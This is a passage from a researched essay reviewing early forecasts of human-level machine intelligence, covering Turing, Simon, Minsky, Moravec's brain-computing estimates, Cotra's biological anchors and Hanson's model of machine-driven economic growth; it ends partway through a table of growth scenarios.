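# The track record of early forecasts of machine intelligence and machine-driven economic growth

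## What the early forecasts said

Since 1950 scientists and economists have forecast when machines will think as well as people and what would then happen to the economy. The earliest forecasters, including the mathematician Alan Turing and the artificial intelligence (AI) pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, relied mostly on their own sense of how fast research was moving. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, reasoned instead from the falling cost of computing, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, from the history of economic growth. A rival group of writers expected a more abrupt change, an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines and their abilities rise very fast. If Moravec and Hanson foresaw events better than this group, the catastrophe that some people fear from AI may be less likely too.

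Four terms recur throughout. Human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well. A program that only plays chess falls far short of this, while a system that could do both a firm's bookkeeping and its chemical research would come much closer. MIPS, short for millions of instructions per second, is the unit Moravec uses for computing speed. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. In 1997 Moravec estimated that matching human behaviour would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. An economy's doubling time is how long it takes to double in size at a given growth rate. At 3.5 per cent a year, it takes about twenty years. A brain emulation (an "upload", or in Hanson's later usage an "em") is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work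 as that person would. An emulation of an experienced lawyer would know the same law as the lawyer, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers could hold.

### Dated and conditional forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction as any claim that narrows what we should expect of the future. Some predictions include a date. They quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. His forecast doesn't depend on any other event, so it can be judged in 2029.

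Other claims are conditional on something else happening first. Armstrong and Sotala's example is from a 1994 essay on uploads, in which Hanson predicted mass unemployment if anyone built a machine of human ability that cost little to run and was easy to copy. Unemployment would follow because owners would keep copying the machines until one more copy earned little more than it cost to run, and a person who needed a higher wage than that would struggle to find work.

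Hanson predicted that most people would no longer hold jobs if machines became as able as people, easy to copy and cheap. The claim fails only if such machines are plentiful and most people still hold jobs. Until then, full employment is not evidence against it, even if a human-level machine exists but costs more to run than a salary, and high unemployment from some other cause would not support it. Critics can still attack the reasoning, or look for the same mechanism on a small scale in trades where software already does most of the work. But a forecaster who makes mainly conditional claims will have few outright failures, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

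### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a test, the imitation game. An interrogator questions a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. Turing believed that in "about fifty years' time" a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would not have "more than 70 per cent chance" of telling the two apart after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

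Later writers often shorten Turing's forecast to a claim that AI would pass the Turing test by 2000. The original is more modest, because holding a five-minute conversation with an average questioner requires much less than doing nearly all the mental work people do. Turing thought a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would be enough, which was about six thousand times that of the Manchester computer of the day. Ordinary home computers had more than that by 2000, but no one had worked out how to program one to meet the conversational standard.

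Turing also forecast that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He did not say how to judge this, but the forecast probably failed, because in 2000 someone who said that computers think could still expect to be contradicted.

### Simon's ten and twenty years

A summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 gave the field its name. The organisers, including Minsky, wrote in their 1955 proposal that ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, class this as a plan, a kind of conditional forecast, and judge it reasonable for its time but very wrong. The forecast can be partly defended, since an advance on one problem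 is much less than a solution to all of them.

On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Simon read out an address that he and his colleague Allen Newell had prepared together. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), distinguishes well-structured problems, which one can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Computers could already solve the first kind. People solve the second with heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search for an answer, and Simon and Newell thought they now knew how to give a computer such rules. Their best evidence was a program they had written with J. C. Shaw that found proofs of mathematical theorems. They could also point to a program that played checkers fairly well and a computer in Illinois that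 composed music. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

Four predictions followed, all for the next ten years:

- A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
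- Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements.

The chess forecast is the easiest to settle. It missed its 1967 deadline by thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion Garry Kasparov over six games until 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. The other three require judgment because they use words like "important" and "considerable". Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, has to ask how far a program's output counts as a discovery before assessing the theorem prediction. Simon judged the forecasts generously, maintaining in a 1994 interview that everything had come true except the chess forecast, which was out by only a factor of four (forty years instead of ten).

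In the same address, Simon made a much larger claim without a deadline. He said that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", which amounts to human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original sources of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, finds Simon's meaning unclear, but thinks that the claim, read alongside the ten-year predictions, suggests very general machines within a few decades.

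In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "doing any work that a man can do". Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes two more forecasts from the same essay. Simon expected machines to be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He also wrote of duplicating the brain's problem-solving that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". The three deadlines fell in 1970, 1980 and 1985, and none was met.

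Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate the boldness of Simon's twenty-year forecast, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. In Simon's example, computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. A firm gains most by using the computers for its accounts, so stenographers become a larger share of its staff even though the machines are better at both jobs. This caveat is about who will do which work, so it doesn't weaken the claim about what machines could do. Langlois reads the essay the same way. A better reason to doubt that the forecast was so bold is Simon's remark that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which is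 hard to reconcile with machines doing every kind of work by 1980.

Simon's economic analysis has held up better than his predicted dates. Langlois finds that, forty years on, the essay's picture of future employment, with people moving out of routine work and into maintenance, design, management and personal service, was remarkably accurate. That picture is in tension with Hanson's conditional forecast. If machines are scarce, firms use them for the tasks where they help most, and people do the rest. But if anyone can copy a machine worker for almost nothing, copies can do the remaining tasks too, and a person's wage cannot stay far above the cost of running a copy. Comparative advantage would still leave people with work, but it would not guarantee that they could live on the pay.

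### Minsky's generation, and a disputed quotation

Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser quotes both passages. If a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but few researchers would have said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence was substantially solved.

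The forecast most often quoted under Minsky's name is also the one least reliably attributed to him. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare and grease a car, then begin to teach itself, reach genius level in a few months, and become incalculably powerful a few months later. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly estimated fifteen years. Minsky's forecast implied a date between 1973 and 1978, and the other researchers' implied 1985, but no such machine had appeared by then.

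Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives further reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who ran the robot project it describes, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article opens with a detailed account of watching the robot roll down a corridor, find a ramp and push a block off a platform, but Raphael said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computer systems throughout his visit. Darrach also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Turing "Ronald".

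This doesn't prove that Minsky never said anything like it. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky expressing that view dates from 1981, after the three to eight years had passed. The 1967 passage is a fair test of Minsky's judgement because it is in his own book, but the 1970 one is better treated as a journalist's report that he rejected.

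### From the first optimists to Moravec and Hanson

The famous failed forecasts, including Simon's and Minsky's, came from the more confident researchers in a divided field. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. A 1972 survey asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent said within twenty years, 32 per cent said in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent said in more than fifty years, or after 2022.

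After about 1973 the experts mostly stopped naming dates. One search of the literature found only three published forecasts of human-level machines by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. According to Muehlhauser, all three extended the trend in computing power until machines matched an estimate of the brain's. Unlike Simon's and Minsky's methods, this one let anyone check the trend and dispute the estimate. By the late 1990s Moravec expected cheap machines to be fast enough in the 2020s.

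Good, a mathematician and wartime cryptologist, described the intelligence explosion as early as 1959. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far more intelligent than the cleverest person, would exist before 2000. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil and Moravec based their dates on the exponential growth of computing. In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if brain emulations came before other kinds of human-level AI, and he later modeled how fast an economy staffed by machines would grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the intelligence explosion central to an argument that AI could destroy humanity.

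| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Computers fool an average questioner three times in ten, after five minutes | About 2000 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion; three other feats | 1967 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines match the brain's problem-solving | 1970 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 |
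| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 |
| Minsky, according to Darrach (Minsky denied it) | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Hanson | 1994 | Mass unemployment, if human-level machines are cheap and easy to copy | No date |
| Moravec | Late 1990s | Cheap computers fast enough to match the brain | 2020s |
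| Kurzweil | By 2012 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |

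## Moravec's forecast from the computing power of the brain

Moravec's forecast grew out of his doctoral work at Stanford University, where he rebuilt the Stanford Cart, a camera on a wheeled platform, to steer by what the camera saw. The cart would stand still for ten to fifteen minutes while a computer processed the images, then roll forward a metre and stop again, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Moravec gave in April 2026. The computer ran at about 1 MIPS, and Moravec concluded that AI researchers mainly lacked computing power.

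Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his supervisor, John McCarthy, argued that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". On McCarthy's view, no one could date the arrival of human-level machines, because no one can predict when such breakthroughs will come. Moravec thought the date depended mostly on the computing power of the brain and the price of computers, both of which he could estimate.

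### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's estimate is of brain-equivalent computing, the speed a computer needs to do the brain's work with efficient programs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, begins with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and robotics researchers had already written programs that do a similar job. The calculation runs as follows:

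1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, so one image takes a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million for the image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
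4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The last step, which is the most doubtful, assumes that a given volume of brain does as much useful computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

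A hundredfold error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would move his forecast date by only about seven years if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, and by about thirteen if it doubles every two years. This is because a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. He could therefore be roughly right about the decade even with a badly wrong estimate for the brain, provided that the price of computing kept falling at a steady rate.

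The estimate also depends on good programs. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) accepts that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. A brain emulation would probably need a faster machine. Moravec has in mind programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without copying each cell. Such programs existed for the retina, but no one knew how to write them for most of the brain.

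Moravec checked his estimate for the human brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly use his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency on a task as unnatural as chess. If so, the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate.

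This is weak support, because no one had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. If the estimate from the retina had been 1,000 million MIPS, Moravec would have needed an efficiency of one three-hundredth, which sounds about as plausible. The comparison is more useful against low estimates. If the brain had only 1 million MIPS, as the neuron counts imply, Kasparov's whole brain would have had less computing power than Deep Blue needed to play him about evenly. That is hard to believe unless Deep Blue's program was very inefficient.

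Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's speed against its memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, which is a round guess, they would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so this implies about 100 million MIPS, which agrees with his estimate.

### How the estimates and dates changed

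The 1998 figure was Moravec's third. His 2004 account lists the earlier ones and what he thought would have to happen for each date to be right.

| Written | Operations per second | Basis | Machine and date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | A million linked chips, about 1984 | An "Apollo scale" effort costing a few billion dollars |
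| Late 1970s | 10^12 | As before | A supercomputer, about 2000 | As much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| 1988 | 10^13 | The retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 | Computing costs keep falling |
| 1998 | 10^14 | The retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer, before 2030 | Computing costs keep falling |

The 1974 version was based on a chart of transistor prices, which had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a chip. Moravec thought engineers might connect a million of these chips within ten years and then use the growing machine to develop the programs. His colleagues, who had worked with 1 MIPS for two decades, thought the estimate of 10^12 horribly pessimistic.

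No government paid for such a project, so the ten-year forecast was never tested. Moravec's later work suggests that it would have failed if anyone had tried, since by 1998 he thought that 100 times as much computing power was necessary as the 10^12 operations a second in the forecast. The version from the late 1970s went untested for the same reason. By the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would pay even for a supercomputer devoted to AI, and he replaced the forecast that depended on a large project with one that needed only ordinary commercial progress.

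Moravec says that he reached his 1988 figure of 10^13 by neuron count, which means multiplying the retina's 10^9 by 10,000, but the neuron counts in his 1998 paper give a ratio of 1,000. However he arrived at 10,000, the multiplier was a matter of judgement, and he later raised it to 100,000. His forecast date hardly moved, because computing costs fell faster in the 1990s than he had projected, which offset the tenfold higher target.

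### Why the machines had to be cheap

In 1998 the fastest supercomputers managed a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought that supercomputers a decade later would be "more than powerful enough" to match a human mind. But he did not expect human-level machines by 2008, because he expected owners to have better uses for a twenty-million-dollar machine than "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

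Moravec then extended the trend in the price of computing. The computing power available at a given cost had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. An AI researcher's machine in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, so it had to become 200,000 times faster to match his estimate for the brain, which takes between seventeen and eighteen doublings. Machines would get there in about 2016 if power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing from the late-1990s pace, though he thought the pace might still quicken.

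Many engineers expected the trend to end. Moravec answered that experienced engineers had written many articles warning that the limit was near in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, and that progress had then sped up. He expected existing methods to last about another decade and new kinds of component, such as single-electron transistors, to take over after that.

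Moravec's economic argument has a gap, because he treats a human-level machine as one worker. In the same paper he points out that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they learn, so each customer's copy of a program is "born" fully educated. A company that spent twenty million dollars developing the first such program could copy it as hardware became cheaper. The company might therefore have reason to pay for an expensive machine long before a $1,000 one could do the same work, much as AI companies later paid for giant data centres.

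### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec needed a reason to think that AI would become more capable as computers got faster, even if his estimates of the brain's computing power and of computer prices were good. He argued that AI programs had improved at about the same rate as the computers available to researchers, and that this also explained why the field had disappointed people for so long.

General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs hardly changed. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to shrinking budgets. In the mid-1960s, American defence funding gave AI researchers the use of $10 million machines. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Prices for a given speed fell at about the same rate as the budgets,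 so a typical program still ran at roughly 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 the machines could hardly get cheaper, and the speed available to a single AI program began to double every year.

Moravec's best evidence is chess, which escaped the stall in computing power. Chess machines brought their sponsors so much publicity that IBM, Control Data, Cray and others lent programmers their best computers. Chess programs went from playing very badly in 1958 to beating the world champion in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. On this account, Simon's ten-year forecast for chess failed because the hardware was not ready, even though chess would get that hardware before other fields did.

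Robot vision shows in smaller steps how ability rose with computing power. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a patch of grey in a complicated scene, and at 100 MIPS a road. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough to give a robot a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings. Programs that read print, recognised speech and drove vehicles across country also began to work in the 1990s as computers got faster.

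The pattern fits his view, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster computers and how much from new ideas. Raw search helps more in chess than in most tasks. The speech recognisers of the 1990s had faster computers, but they also used statistical methods that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. Moravec would answer that these methods needed the faster computers, which is probably true, but people still had to invent the methods.

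### 2010 or 2028?

People who cite Moravec's 1988 forecast disagree about what it was. In December 2021, MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with an imaginary Moravec (MIRI 2021). The imaginary Moravec introduces his book with the claim that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI", meaning human-level machines. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeated the date in February 2022, according to the entry *Hans Moravec* in an index to the blog.

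Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Jacob Cannell, who write about the future of AI, have objected that Moravec did not say this. His book supports them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) says that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030. The section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Two pages later he describes the robot that will work beside people "in half a century", or about 2038. He expects it to reason far better than a person and to see and move roughly as well as one.

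*Mind Children* gives 2010 as the date when a supercomputer would be fast enough. Yudkowsky's reading also assumes that human-level AI arrives as soon as any machine reaches that speed. Moravec held a similar view in the 1970s, provided someone paid for the machine, but by 1988 he no longer expected anyone to fund it. In 2004 he noted that several supercomputers could already do more than 10^13 operations a second, the figure from *Mind Children*, but that robotics researchers could not use them. He did not take this as a sign that human-level AI was due.

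It is less clear whether "human equivalence" in 2028 means machines that think as well as people or only cheap computers fast enough to do so. In the publisher's summary of the book, it means the machines themselves. Moravec's other statements put full human ability somewhat later. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that by around 2040 there would be "no job that people can do better than robots". In the 1998 paper, he likewise expected affordable hardware in the 2020s but allowed "another half century" for machines to master the hardest human skills, including hand-eye coordination and social interaction. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), the essayist Gwern also separates the hardware forecast, which he calls remarkably accurate, from a forecast of human-level AI by about 2040.

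On the fairest reading, Moravec forecast in 1988 that computers with the brain's processing power would be cheap by about 2028 to 2030, and that machines would match or surpass people at about the same time or within the following decade. Neither deadline had passed by December 2026.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Yudkowsky's main criticism, that no one can date human-level AI from the brain's computing power, applies even to the corrected date. He says the timing depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at any given level of knowledge. The power needed falls as knowledge grows, and human-level AI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing power meets that need. Moravec had a good graph of the available power, but no one has a graph of how the power needed falls over time.

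The brain gives one data point, the amount of computing that evolution's design for intelligence uses. Yudkowsky thinks a skilled designer could use much less. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to perform an enormous number of operations at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. Evolution also had no foresight, and it produced the human capacity for general thought quite recently. But a designer who knows little might need far more computing than the brain uses, so even a perfect measurement of the brain would not give a date for machine intelligence.

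Yudkowsky makes the same point with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, so comparing their operations per second is no better than comparing their watts.

The analogy is a fair criticism of comparing totals alone, but Moravec did more than that. He estimated how many computer instructions nerve tissue was equivalent to by using programs that did the retina's job. He could also show that vision and chess programs got better on faster machines, whereas giving a computer more electricity does not by itself improve its programs. Yudkowsky's objection does hold for the jump from the retina to the rest of the brain. Moravec knew how many instructions it takes to detect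 an edge because someone had written a program that did it, but no one had written a program for planning a career or understanding a joke.

Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that large errors hardly matter, because an estimate wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date by only ten years if computing power doubles annually. He adds that evolution is a poor designer, so human engineers with as much computing power should not need much longer to find something that works. Yudkowsky answers that the same reasoning implies supercomputers should already match the sight and agility of spiders.

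Christiano replies that forecasts of this kind since about 1990 have mostly pointed to the 2020s or 2030s, and that those dates look good compared with the results of any other method. Yudkowsky names no method with a better record. He admits in the dialogue that in 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. He advises saying "I don't know" and planning for no more than two years' warning. His position is consistent, since someone who thinks the timing is unpredictable doesn't have to offer another date. But if brain-based estimates carried no information, their success so far would be luck, and we can't rule that out with evidence from only one main trend and a handful of forecasters.

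Moravec was wrong about the algorithms, but his dates remained plausible for almost forty years, which counts against Yudkowsky's view that ignorance of the algorithms is enough to ruin a forecast. Moravec said in a 2026 interview that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. He had not taken seriously the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton was developing down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. Huxiu reports him saying that AI is nevertheless broadly on the course he predicted, and that sometimes one just gets lucky.

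Yudkowsky also cites a rule of thumb from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Moravec did push his dates back during the 1970s, as the funding conditions he had set were not met. From 1988 his dates stayed roughly the same. He gave 2020 or 2030 in 1988, the 2020s in 1998 and about 2030 in 2004, so the time remaining shrank.

### Cotra's biological anchors

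In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most elaborate forecast of this type, known as "biological anchors". She set out to account for the computing needed for training, which Moravec had omitted. His 10^14 operations a second would run a finished mind, but a modern neural network first has to learn from enormous amounts of data, and this can take far more computing than any single use of the trained network. Moravec had seen part of this in 1998, when he wrote that factories might train robot programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors, but he did not allow for training in the date he forecast.

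Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) explains how Cotra's model works. The model starts with GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, which took about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra estimated the figure for a human-level system by taking a weighted average of several guesses, the "anchors". Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how long a task the system would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She then estimated how fast higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would close the gap between GPT-3 and a human-level system. The model's median date for reaching human level was about 2050.

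Unlike Moravec, Cotra allowed for better algorithms. She assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this was far too neat. At that rate, he argued, algorithms had become only about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with fifty times the computing power and the methods of 2006 could have matched the best AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because the neural networks of 2006 stopped improving when people made them deeper. He expected a new approach to make her calculation obsolete, and he thought her estimate of 2050 was too late.

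He was right about the date, though so far for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well, and that no new approach has made her measurements useless. Her large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30 per cent a year and which was actually about 200 per cent. Combined with the growth in hardware, this meant that effective computing power grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had expected. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes less than twelve years to close at the actual rate, compared with more than twenty-one at the rate she expected.

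Cotra's error came from thin evidence. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved about every sixteen months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers could not aim at it directly, as they could at an image test. Later work found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 the image test was easy. Even without her adjustment, the study implied efficiency gains of only about 70 per cent a year. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that she put her effort into the wrong parts of the model.

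In 2025 John Crox tested a later version of the model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's median was 2043. When Crox used growth rates measured by the research group Epoch AI, the answer became 2030. Astral Codex Ten finds this encouraging for forecasters, since correcting one or two numbers repairs the result. It also shows how fragile the original was, because Cotra's model had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values, which made it too confident.

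Crox's date of 2030 is close to the one Moravec gave in 1988, but partly by coincidence. Moravec asked when a $1,000 computer could run a mind, while Cotra and Davidson asked when a company could afford to train one, and the two could happen in different decades. Crox also had five years of measurements that Cotra lacked in 2020, so his result is better as an explanation of her error than as evidence that anyone could have avoided it.

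## Hanson's model of an economy staffed by machines

Moravec and Cotra tried to work out when human-level machines would become affordable, while Hanson used the standard theory of economic growth to work out what would then happen to output and wages. He announced a first version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, posted to a mailing list on 30 September 1998. Its main results were that steady growth could easily become ten times faster or more, and that wages could fall as fast as computer prices do. He revised it as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001).

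Hanson's forecast is conditional. He gives no date for the invention of machine intelligence, because he treats it as something that gradually gets cheaper until employers prefer it to people. The paper mentions 2025, but that date comes from his separate study of economic history.

### Adding machine workers to a standard model

Hanson changed an ordinary textbook model as little as he could. Output depends on technology and on three inputs:

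Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. With α at 0.25, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. The inputs are complements, so more of one makes the others more valuable, as a spreadsheet makes an accountant's hour worth more.

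Hanson includes machine workers in the labour term by setting L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to take a person's place. A computer can therefore help people, as part of M, or replace them, as part of U.

Hanson's value of 0.25 for α covers only raw labour, because the model counts education and training as capital, and he was deliberately choosing cautious numbers. It looks low beside the share of income that goes to wages in rich countries, which his later article for engineers, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), gives as about two thirds.

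### When investors buy machine workers

Someone who buys a computer gives up the interest the money would have earned, and the computer loses value as new ones get cheaper. If P is the price, I the interest rate and c the rate at which prices fall, a year's use of the machine costs (I + c) × P. Prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a machine worker that costs $100,000 therefore has to earn about $40,000 a year. If people will do the same job for $30,000, no one buys the machine, even if it works perfectly.

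Once the price drops below $75,000, the machine is cheaper than the person. Investors then keep adding machine workers until wages equal the yearly cost of a machine. Computer prices don't have to fall for this to happen. If anyone can build such machines at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

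### The growth formula

Hanson looks for a steady state, in which output grows at a constant rate g. Ordinary capital then grows at the same rate as output. The number of computers grows faster, at g + c, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Weighting each input's growth by its exponent gives g = a + αh + βg + γ(g + c), where a is general technical progress and h is population growth. Solving for g gives

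g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

The numerator adds up the effects of technical progress, extra people and cheaper computers. The denominator is less than 1, so dividing by it makes the total larger. This increase reflects investors putting some of the extra output into more capital and computers, which then produce more output.

When machines take over the work, people become a negligible part of the labour force. The number of workers then grows as fast as the number of computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes the original α + γ.

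Hanson set β at 0.5, γ at 0.02, technical progress at 1 per cent a year and population growth at 1.5 per cent, with computer prices halving every two years. Before the change, growth is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, growth is (1 + 9.36) / 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. The 45 per cent rate is continuous, so after a year the economy would be about 57 per cent larger.

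When machines can do workers' jobs in Hanson's model, the numerator of the growth-rate formula becomes five times as large, because falling computer prices then make labour cheaper too. The denominator roughly halves, because investors can produce workers as well as machines and buildings. Together these changes make growth about ten times as fast.

### How much the result depends on the numbers

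The first three rows below are Hanson's cases. The last two apply his formula to slower falls in computer prices.

| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a labour share of 0.05 | 4.3% | 31% | 27 months |
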